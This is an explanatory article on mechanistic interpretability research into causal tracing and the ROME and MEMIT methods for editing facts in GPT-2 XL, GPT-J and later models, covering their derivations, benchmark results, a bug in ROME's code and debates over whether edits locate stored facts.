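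Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise itself is the problem, and they looked for evidence in GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, where the model has to pick the right one of two names in the prompt. A few attention heads do this by attending to the right name and copying it. On normal prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the heads' attention to them swapped too. With noise, the heads split their attention, putting 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one.

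They then restored another group of heads, which normally direct the copying heads to the right name. This fully recovered the model's original preference after a swap but only about half of it after noise, so the noise had evidently disrupted more than the information it was supposed to remove. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from a smaller model on a task where the answer is in the prompt, so it may not apply to factual recall in GPT-2 XL.

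They recommend swapping where possible but do not claim that results from noise are illusory or inflated. Noise doesn't always produce the sharper pattern. When they traced addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did.

Meng and colleagues had already checked whether their results depended on the exact form of corruption. In one test they also added noise to the token after the subject, in case the last subject token seemed important only because it was the last corrupted one. The effects became somewhat smaller but remained concentrated at the end of the subject's name. In other tests they matched the noise to the average and covariance of real embeddings, or drew it from a uniform distribution. Both changes reduced the effects but left the pattern in place. When they cut the noise to one standard deviation, the corrupted run differed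 so little from the clean one that there was hardly any effect to trace.

They also found an early site in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, though at different layers, and in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. These checks are good evidence that the result does not depend on one arbitrary setting. They don't resolve the objection about unnatural inputs, because they all still add random noise to embeddings, and even noise with the statistics of real embeddings doesn't produce the embedding of a real word.

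A later study co-written by David Bau, who also worked on the original, gives better evidence that the early site isn't purely a product of noise. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) followed Zhang and Nanda's recommendation and swapped subjects, such as Michael Jordan for Pelé, to avoid states that normal text would never produce. They mainly studied Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent model with no attention or MLP layers. Across 400 facts, restoring hidden states had a strong effect in the early and middle layers at the subject's last token. In Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, MLP outputs had effects at the early site but not at the late one. Subject swapping can therefore reveal the pattern that Meng and colleagues described, but Zhang and Nanda did not find the sharp peak when they tested swapping in GPT-2 XL.

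Researchers still use noise. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it at the original three standard deviations to models that generate text by filling in masked words. It also notes that traces tend to be sharper for facts the model gives with high confidence, which is a reason for caution about a sample with an average probability of 27.0%. Noise is appealing partly because it works on any prompt, while swapping needs a second subject with a different answer and the same number of tokens.

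### How many layers, and which measure

The sharpness of the peak also depends on restoring several layers together. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL one at a time and found at most a weak peak in the middle layers, with either kind of corruption. With noise, restoring neighboring layers together produced a higher peak than summing their single-layer effects, by a factor of 1.40 for groups of three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten.

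Joint restoration may have a larger effect because the layers do something together that none of them can do alone, such as building up the answer in stages. This would agree with Meng and colleagues' conclusion that the information accumulates across layers. Alternatively, restoring ten layers may simply keep ten corrupted outputs out of the residual stream. In either case, the 6.6 points for MLPs come from restoring a block of ten layers, about a fifth of the network, so they don't support claims about any single layer.

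The choice of measure affects which token seems important. Besides probability, Zhang and Nanda used the logit difference. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability, and the logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus the logit of the other subject's answer. They summed the effects of MLP restoration over all layers at the last subject token and divided this by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

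| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

A ratio above 1 means the last token has the larger total effect. The last token has the larger total with both kinds of corruption when effects are measured by probability, as in the original study. When they are measured by logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total if the corruption is noise.

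On both measures, the ratio is higher with swapped subjects than with noise. Swapping thus weakens the evidence that particular middle layers are special, but it strengthens the evidence that the last subject token is. In GPT-2 XL, the evidence for the token is stronger than the evidence for the layers, although these two parts of the original finding are often presented together.

### Attention at the last token

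Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, removed the subject in a third way. They replaced the embeddings of its tokens with a constant vector, which can't contain information about the particular subject because it is the same for every prompt. They trained this vector so that the model would lose as little of the answer's probability as possible when the chosen component was restored. They argue that random noise can insert misleading information, and they wanted to remove information without doing that.

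They tested this on facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The average probability of the answer was 30.6% on clean prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The higher probability with noise fits their point that noise removes only part of the information about the subject, since it is added to the original embedding and doesn't replace it.

Li and Janson's clearest results concern attention at the last token of the prompt, where, under the hypothesis, the model copies information from the subject. They measured the share of the lost probability that each restoration recovered. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. Restoring groups centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. Restoring layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8%.

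The peak is higher partly because the method's training makes each component's measured effect as large as possible, but that can't explain why the effects of layers 15 to 23 became smaller. So while swapping subjects flattened the MLP peak, a different corruption made the attention peak sharper, at almost the same layers where Meng and colleagues had found it with noise.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran causal traces on grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "is" and "are" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". They could not make out the division between an early site, where MLPs dominate, and a late site, where attention does. They also found that many traces of facts lack this division, and report that this holds for averages as well as for single prompts.

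Niu and colleagues accept that different layers handle different phases of producing a word, but they think it is too simple to say that MLPs recall facts and attention copies them. The exceptions that Meng and colleagues published also suggest this. An average over 1,000 prompts can show a clear division even if many of the individual facts don't, so it can't establish how GPT-2 XL produced any particular answer.

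## How do ROME and MEMIT change a fact?

Causal tracing doesn't change the model's weights, so Meng and colleagues had to edit them to test their hypothesis that middle MLP layers store facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), rewrites one matrix in one MLP layer so that GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with, for example, "Paris". Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once. A successful edit may not show where the model stored the original fact.

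### An MLP layer as a memory

Meng and colleagues call the longer vector inside an MLP layer, just before the matrix W_proj, the key, k. Multiplying k by W_proj (W from here on) gives the layer's output, which they call the value, v = Wk. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.

In a layer whose keys have only two numbers, the matrix W returns its first column for the key (1, 0) and its second column for (0, 1). To store a city under the first key, a researcher would replace the first column with a vector that later layers turn into the city's name. This would not change what W returns for the second key.

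Real keys overlap, and a layer receives far more of them than it could keep separate. So W can only satisfy WK ≈ V, with the sum of squared errors as small as possible, where the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the matching values. The idea of using a matrix as a memory this way dates from 1972. In this view, a memory belongs to the whole pattern of activity in the layer, whereas earlier work on transformers treated each neuron as having its own key.

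### ROME's three steps

Suppose the goal is to make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris.

The first step is to compute k*, the key at the last subject token, "Needle". Meng and colleagues edit layer 18, close to where MLP outputs had their largest effect in causal tracing. The key depends on the words before the subject, so they average it over several short texts that end in the subject's name:

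k* = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject and xⱼ is one of N random beginnings that the model generates. The main text describes 50 beginnings, while the appendix describes 20. Leaving out the beginnings lowered ROME's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1, but using more or longer ones made almost no difference.

The second step is to find the value v*. Meng and colleagues replace the layer's output at "Needle" with a trial vector z, and adjust z by gradient descent for up to 20 steps to make this loss small:

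L(z) = (1/N) Σ −log P_z[o* | xⱼ + p] + D_KL( P_z[x | p′] ‖ P[x | p′] )

The first term is small when the model gives the new object o*, "Paris", a high probability after the prompt p. The second term is a KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the model's predictions after p′, "Space Needle is a", with and without the trial vector. It therefore penalizes vectors that change what kind of thing the model predicts the Space Needle to be. Meng and colleagues call this change "essence drift".

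The second step searches for a vector that the later layers turn into "Paris", without changing any weights. This means nobody has to know in advance which vector stands for Paris.

The third step writes the new pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The difference v* − Wk* is the desired output minus the layer's current output. The matrix C = KKᵀ describes which directions are most common among the existing keys. The update multiplies a column vector by a row vector, which always gives a matrix of rank one, so the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

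### Where the formula comes from

The derivation assumes that W is already the least-squares solution for the memories in the layer. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix W′ should also keep the error on the old memories as small as possible, but it has to satisfy W′k* = v* exactly. The standard way to minimize something under a constraint is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier, here the vector Λ. This changes the condition to

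W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹, and using the fact that C is symmetric, gives the update rule W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Only Λ is still unknown. Substituting the rule into W′k* = v* gives

Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = v*

The product (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number, so dividing by it gives Λ.

The starting assumption is an idealization, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict words, not to minimize this error. Researchers also can't observe K, the keys of everything the layer has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys of 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, although OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training data. They include all kinds of tokens, not only names, so the estimate should mostly reflect ordinary English. Only the relative sizes of C's entries matter, because multiplying C by a constant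 leaves the update unchanged.

### A small example

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a layer with two-number keys and values. Let W be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged, and let

C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], k* = (1, 1), v* = (2, 1)

Each inner bracket is a row of the matrix. The 4 and the 1 mean that existing keys use the first direction more heavily than the second. The calculation then runs as follows:

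- C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1)
- (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
- v* − Wk* = (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0)
- Λ = (1, 0) / 1.25 = (0.8, 0)
- Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ = [[0.2, 0.8], [0, 0]]
- W′ = [[1.2, 0.8], [0, 1]]

Multiplying W′ by k* gives (1.2 + 0.8, 0 + 1) = (2, 1), so the layer now returns v*. The output for a key in the commonly used direction, (1, 0), moves only from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0). The output for a key in the less used direction, (0, 1), moves four times as far, from (0, 1) to (0.8, 1).

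An update that ignored C would have changed both directions by 0.5. If we square each change and weight it by how much existing keys use that direction, the total is 1.25 for that update (4 × 0.5² + 0.5²) and 0.8 for ROME's (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²).

The example also shows why edits affect other subjects. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. This change is zero for a key such as (4, −1), but usually not for keys that resemble k*. If another Seattle landmark has a key similar to the Space Needle's, the edit also pushes the model's answer for that landmark toward Paris.

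### How well ROME's edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 records from CounterFact, making each edit separately. Every edit replaces a true object with a false one, which the model initially tends to consider less likely. They used three main scores:

- Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the new object is more probable than the true one on the prompt used for the edit.
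- The paraphrase score is the same percentage for rewordings of that prompt.
- The neighborhood score is the percentage of prompts about neighboring subjects for which the true object is still more probable than the new one.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
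| None (unedited GPT-2 XL) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning here means further training of one MLP matrix on the new fact. MEND is a separate network that learns to predict suitable weight changes. Every method in the table can make GPT-2 XL repeat the new fact, so the methods differ little in efficacy. Ordinary fine-tuning generalizes fairly well to paraphrases but also changes the answers for most neighbors. Limiting the weight changes protects the neighbors, but the edit then fails on about half of the paraphrases. ROME does well on both paraphrases and neighbors.

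ROME's edits usually pass these pairwise comparisons by a wide margin. After an edit, the new object's probability is on average 97.9 percentage points higher than the true object's on the original prompt and 62.7 points higher on paraphrases.

An edit also changes generated text beyond the edited sentence. After an edit that made medicine the field of the physicist Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister, and that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The edit counts as specific because it left Millikan's field unchanged, so for a model that knows few facts, specificity partly means preserving its mistakes.

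Some edits changed more than Meng and colleagues intended. After they edited the model to say that Microsoft developed the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, it once described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, even though the loss includes a term meant to prevent such changes. Edits also work in only one direction. Editing the sentence "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which requires a separate edit.

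Human raters found text written after ROME edits less fluent than text written after fine-tuning, although an automatic measure of fluency gave the two methods almost the same score. Fifteen volunteers compared passages written after 50 different edits by ROME and by fine-tuning with limited weight changes. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The automatic measure, which was 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for fine-tuning, is based on the variety of short word sequences in a text and falls when the model repeats itself. A passage can avoid repetition and still read badly, so a normal score is weak evidence that an edit did no harm.

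### How MEMIT writes many facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed MEMIT to insert thousands at once. They based the method on causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, which had pointed to a series of MLP layers, but ran all their editing experiments on the larger models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" chose which layers to edit by tracing 501 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly and repeating the severing test, which holds the MLP outputs at the last subject token at their corrupted values. Severing made the largest difference at layers 3 to 8, so the paper edited those layers in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX it edited layers 6 to 10.

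For each fact, MEMIT then searches for a vector z that would make the model produce the new object if it replaced the whole hidden state at the last of these layers. The gap between z and the current state is what the MLP layers together have to add. MEMIT works upward, and at layer l it aims to add this share of the remaining gap, where L is the last edited layer:

1 / (L − l + 1)

In GPT-J, layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. If every layer meets its target exactly, each closes a sixth of the original gap. After changing each layer, MEMIT runs the model again, because a change in one layer alters the keys in the layers above. Meng and colleagues spread the change out because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust.

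Within a layer, MEMIT solves for all the facts at once. The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the differences between the values the layer should return for them and the values it returns now. The update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This comes from minimizing the squared error on old and new memories together, whereas ROME requires the new memory to be exact. In the two-number example, ROME's new matrix returns (2, 1) for the edited key. MEMIT's rule, with C₀ equal to the same C, would return about (1.56, 1), closing 56% of the gap.

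The overall size of C₀ therefore matters in MEMIT, unlike in ROME. If C₀ were ten times as large in the example, MEMIT would close only 11% of the gap. Meng and colleagues set the size with a factor, λ, which was 15,000 for GPT-J. When they varied λ, larger values preserved more of the model's original behavior but made the edits less effective.

Their main experiment inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into one model. ROME made its edits one after another, each on top of the last.

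| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | None | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 23.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 |

ROME worked well for up to 10 edits, but it was already getting worse at 32, and with more edits it scored no better than random guessing. Fine-tuning scored well on efficacy, but the model could no longer write normal text. Its fluency score fell from 622.4 to 293.9, compared with 619.9 after MEMIT. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalized better to paraphrases than MEMIT did, probably because ROME forces the new memory to be exact.

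MEMIT also did well at inserting 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J. Accuracy, measured as how often the right answer was the model's top choice, rose from 26.4% to 96.7% on the edited statements and from 25.8% to 89.7% on paraphrases, and fell only from 27.0% to 26.6% on unrelated facts. Meng and colleagues also inserted the constellations of 289 stars, and GPT-J's accuracy rose from 53% to 86%.

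Editing more of the selected layers in GPT-J improved all the scores, while editing late MLP layers or attention layers gave considerably worse results. The 10,000 edits took 7.4 hours, mostly because the program searched for the vectors z one at a time.

### How one edit can break GPT-2 XL

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a single ROME edit can ruin GPT-2 XL. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. An edit that changed the manufacturer of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft raised the model's perplexity to 6,274.74, compared with 68.38 after an edit that moved Vanderbilt University's headquarters from Nashville to Toronto.

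The Motion edit also reduced the model's accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, to 54.6%, compared with 70.8% after the Vanderbilt edit. Yet the standard checks showed no problem. The Motion edit got a perfect score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged, while the harmless Vanderbilt edit got zero, and the fluency measure was close to normal for both. Checks on a few prompts can therefore fail to detect that a model has largely stopped working.

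Two groups independently traced these failures to a mistake in ROME's published code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, show that the code mixes two versions of the key. One is the average over random beginnings, k*, as in the formula. The other, kᵘ, comes from the subject's name with nothing before it. The code computes

Λ = (v* − Wkᵘ) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀkᵘ)

This hardly matters when the two keys are similar, but the denominator can be close to zero when they are very different. Suppose kᵘ is (1, −0.2) in the two-number example, while k* is still (1, 1). The denominator falls from 1.25 to 0.05, and the update becomes [[5, 20], [6, 24]] instead of [[0.2, 0.8], [0, 0]]. The edit succeeds because the new matrix still returns (2, 1) for kᵘ, but it distorts the output for almost every other key.

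The same thing happens in GPT-2 XL. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared edits that broke the model with ordinary ones. The denominator averaged 0.04 for the destructive edits and 9.60 for the others. The worst destructive edit raised perplexity from 68.77 to 26,084.66, while no ordinary edit in their sample raised it above 74.32.

Nearly all the destructive edits in GPT-2 XL had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and Yang and colleagues found that its keys differ considerably from those of later tokens. Putting random text before the subject made its keys normal. The token's position embedding also plays a part, but changing it did not fully prevent the problem. Llama 2 and some other newer models avoid this failure because they add a special token before every text.

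Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapse. For 5,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues report almost the same scores with the corrected code as with the original:

| Code | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9 | 96.4 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| Corrected | 99.0 | 95.8 | 76.4 | 89.2 |

The mistake therefore did not inflate ROME's published scores for single edits. But when Yang and colleagues tested the corrected method on the facts that used to break the model, only 5.19% of the edits worked on the original prompts, because the subject still came first and its key did not match the averaged one. Adding a random beginning to each test prompt raised the success rate to 100%, but only 16.88% of the edits carried over to paraphrases.

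Even for ordinary edits, Yang and colleagues found that only 41.88% carried over to paraphrases, far below the 95.8 in the table for the same model, dataset and correction. This is probably because Gupta and colleagues only compare the new object with the true one, whereas Yang and colleagues base their measure on the tokens the model actually predicts.

### Repeated edits

Damage also builds up when researchers keep editing the same model. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts and inserted the facts one after another into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so no edit contradicted another.

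At first, nearly all new ROME edits succeeded, but the models slowly forgot earlier edits, gave more wrong answers about neighboring subjects and did worse on other language tasks. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the sample, a single edit made the model lose almost all earlier edits at once and left it unable to do the other tasks. MEMIT also led to gradual forgetting followed by a sudden breakdown.

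Gupta and colleagues used the original ROME code, and *Rebuilding ROME* later attributed the sudden breakdowns to the mixed keys. MEMIT's published formula has no such denominator, so its breakdown probably has another cause. The gradual forgetting is also a separate problem, and it remained with the corrected code. After 5,000 consecutive edits with that code, GPT-J had an efficacy of 97.9, compared with 62.4 with the original code. But its neighborhood score was 59.5, compared with 80.6 when the same edits were made separately. Gupta and colleagues report similar trends for GPT-2 XL.

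In the experiment that compared ROME and MEMIT on 10,000 facts, ROME scored no better than guessing, but it may have been running with the faulty code. Some of MEMIT's advantage probably came from that fault rather than from spreading edits over several layers.

### Testing edits by free generation

Most tests of editing are easier than ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the usual tests with one in which the edited model writes its answer freely. They used 19,249 questions from three datasets, including Natural Questions, and edited each model on questions it had answered wrongly. They tested Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but not GPT-2 XL, and used a corrected version of ROME.

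The usual tests help the model in two main ways. First, they use teacher forcing, which means the tester supplies the correct token after each prediction, whatever the model produced. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that gets the first name wrong is still given "Wilhelm" before it predicts the next token. Second, the tester cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. In the free test, the model continues from its own words until it stops naturally, and another language model judges the answer.

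| Model | Method | Usual test, one edit | Free test, one edit | Free test, after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral | ROME | 84.5% | 55.5% | 0.1% |
| Mistral | MEMIT | 85.0% | 56.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 | ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 | MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |

On Llama 2, six editing methods succeeded an average of 38.5% of the time in the free test, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. ROME and MEMIT did better than the 38.5% average, which includes one method that succeeded only 1.2% of the time.

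The cutoff accounts for much of the difference. Yang and colleagues tested its effect separately on 3,000 questions with Llama 3. Models edited with ROME answered 95.4% of the questions correctly when they generated their own tokens but had to stop at the correct length, and 47.8% when they could continue. Some models repeated the answer many times, and others added something false. For example, one gave the right answer, "April 1st", and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

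In this kind of failure, the model produced the new answer and then went wrong, which doesn't mean that the edit failed. The free test combines two abilities, giving the right answer and stopping after it. Adding instructions to the prompt helped with stopping, and ROME's score without the cutoff rose to 55.6%. But its score with the cutoff fell from 95.4% to 78.3%, so the edits were also less reliable when the prompt differed from the one used to make them. The lower figures are the relevant ones for someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes.

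The results for 1,000 consecutive edits are hard to reconcile with those Gupta and colleagues report in *Rebuilding ROME*. The corrected ROME had also almost completely failed the usual tests by then, with between 3.4% and 11.4% of edits succeeding, but they found that GPT-J still preferred the new object in 97.9% of cases after 5,000 edits. The more lenient pairwise score can't fully explain the difference, because the new object's probability in GPT-J was still 72 points higher on average. The studies also used different models and facts, and neither tested which of these differences matters.

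MEMIT also wasn't built to edit one fact at a time. On Llama 3, it did best when it wrote all 1,000 facts in a single batch, and it did much worse with smaller batches. Even the best result for 1,000 edits was below 30%.

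## Does a successful edit show where a fact was stored?

Causal tracing had suggested that GPT-2 XL stores facts in its middle MLP layers, and Meng and colleagues built ROME to test this. They reasoned that if it were true, rewriting one of those layers should change a fact, even in paraphrased prompts, without changing facts about other subjects. ROME's edits mostly worked this way, and the researchers concluded that they understood not only "where factual associations are stored, but also how".

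A successful edit doesn't by itself show where a fact was stored, because an edit could also succeed in a layer that never held the fact, as long as that layer can influence the answer. Comparing edits in different places gives better evidence.

### The sweep over layers and tokens

Meng and colleagues made this comparison by running ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalization was highest at layer 18, close to where the effect of MLP outputs peaked in causal tracing. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, affected other subjects, or both.

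There is another explanation for the match with tracing. At "Space", the model has not yet read "Needle", so a key taken there can't identify the building. The lowest layers at "Needle" have not yet combined the whole name either. By the highest layers, attention has already copied information from "Needle" to the end of the prompt, so a change there comes too late. The middle layers at the last subject token would therefore be a good place to intervene on a subject, regardless of where the model stores its facts.

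The best layer also depends on the editing method. Meng and colleagues used 50 CounterFact records to find the best layer for ordinary fine-tuning, and chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. For fine-tuning with limited weight changes, they chose layer 0 in both models. If the best layer for editing showed where a model stores facts, it should be the same for these methods as for ROME.

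Researchers can also read too much into small differences between layers. Li, Chen and Wang (2024) adapted ROME to change relations instead of objects in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, and concluded that early layers matter more. Edits succeeded 99.82% of the time at layer 5 and 100% at layer 17. On paraphrases, they scored 41.07% at layer 5 and 40.71% at layer 17, a difference of two items out of 560. The unedited model already scored 39.29%.

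### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

The sweep compares averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the match holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing shows that one fact depends on layer 5 and another on layer 17, editing layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second.

They used GPT-J and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly, meaning that the true object appeared somewhere in the first 36 tokens of its continuation. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time and calculated what share of the lost probability came back. They then made separate ROME edits at nine of the model's 28 layers and gave each edit a rewrite score:

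(P_after[o*] − P_before[o*]) / (1 − P_before[o*])

Here o* is the new object. If an edit raises its probability from 1% to 80%, the score is 0.79 / 0.99, or about 0.80.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet edits in those layers still worked. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work very slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

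Hase and colleagues also used regression to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains:

| Score after a ROME edit to GPT-J | Explained by layer | Explained by tracing | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighborhood | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% |

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from failures at that one layer. There is also little variation for tracing to predict at layers where nearly every edit succeeds. Paraphrase scores are a fairer test because the choice of layer leaves most of their variation unexplained, but tracing still explains only an additional 2.4 percentage points.

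Hase and colleagues then tried to make editing more like tracing. One variant erased the true object instead of inserting a false one. The fact's location should matter most for this kind of edit, but adding tracing results to the choice of layer explained at most 0.3 points more of the variation in rewrite scores. Tracing added the most, up to 3.2 points, when the edit trained the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject, the same kind of input that tracing uses.

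A fact may also be spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues separately analyzed 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added only 0.2 points. They also repeated two of the editing tasks in GPT-2 XL and found similar results, with tracing adding at most about 2 points.

These results show that tracing doesn't predict edit success, but they don't show which method is at fault. Tracing may be bad at locating individual facts, in which case edit success could still depend on where they are stored. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of correlation when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of adding noise, so the problem is less likely to be specific to noise.

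### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing and editing answer different questions, and they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing is used to find which activations carry information about the answer, while editing shows where a change to the weights will alter the answer. A fact may be stored in one place, but an edit could change the answer at any point the information passes through on its way to the output.

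This reply defends tracing against the negative result, but if tracing and editing answer different questions, a successful edit can't confirm what tracing found either. Hase and colleagues accept this, and note that many other studies have used edits to check their claims about where facts are stored.

They propose that edits work in so many layers because an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates across five or ten others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact.

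The two papers disagree about whether this is plausible, although both cite the same study, *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* by Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021). Meng and colleagues cite it for the claim that swapping layers barely changes a transformer's behavior. Hase and colleagues cite it for the claim that arbitrary swaps do great damage, which would make their own hypothesis surprising. Both claims can be true if small changes in layer order are harmless and large ones are not.

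### How an edit can work without a stored fact

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) offer a mechanism for this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied interventions that change an activation along only one direction. Researchers use these interventions to look for the direction that represents a feature, such as the city a landmark is in.

The problem appears in a layer whose key (the vector that the matrix W multiplies) has only two numbers. Suppose W gives the first number no weight, and a positive second number pushes the model toward "Rome". The key is (−1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (1, 0) for the Colosseum. Only the first number differs between the landmarks, and it has no effect on the output, so this layer plays no part in choosing the city.

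Now take the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, and replace the Eiffel Tower's component along v with the Colosseum's:

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the model moves toward "Rome". But replacing the Eiffel Tower's whole key with the Colosseum's gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the answer, so the first result doesn't show that v represents the city. The first intervention used a difference that doesn't affect W's output to activate a normally dormant pathway.

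Real layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2, the key is four times as long as the MLP's output, so W must map a subspace with at least three quarters of the key's dimensions to zero.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL. They took pairs of facts that the model recalled correctly and used gradient descent to find a direction in an MLP layer that would switch one answer to the other. The directions often switched the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that W ignores. Replacing the layer's entire key also had a negligible effect, so the layer was not normally carrying the difference between the two answers.

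They also connected these interventions to ROME. A rank-one edit adds (bᵀx)a to the layer's output, where x is the key, b determines which keys trigger the change, and a is the change itself. Removing the key's component along a vector v, which need not have length one, adds −(vᵀx)Wv. The two are nearly the same if v has the form

v = αW⁺a + u, where Wu = 0

The term αW⁺a moves the output in the right direction. The vector u does not affect the output by itself, so it can be adjusted freely to respond to the right subject. In many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely approximated ROME's edits. Without u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

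The dependence on u comes partly from the construction, since u is the only part free to match the subject. The experiment therefore doesn't show that layer 18 contains no facts, but it does explain how ROME can succeed in a layer that contains none. The edit needs a key that identifies the subject and an output that later layers will turn into the new object.

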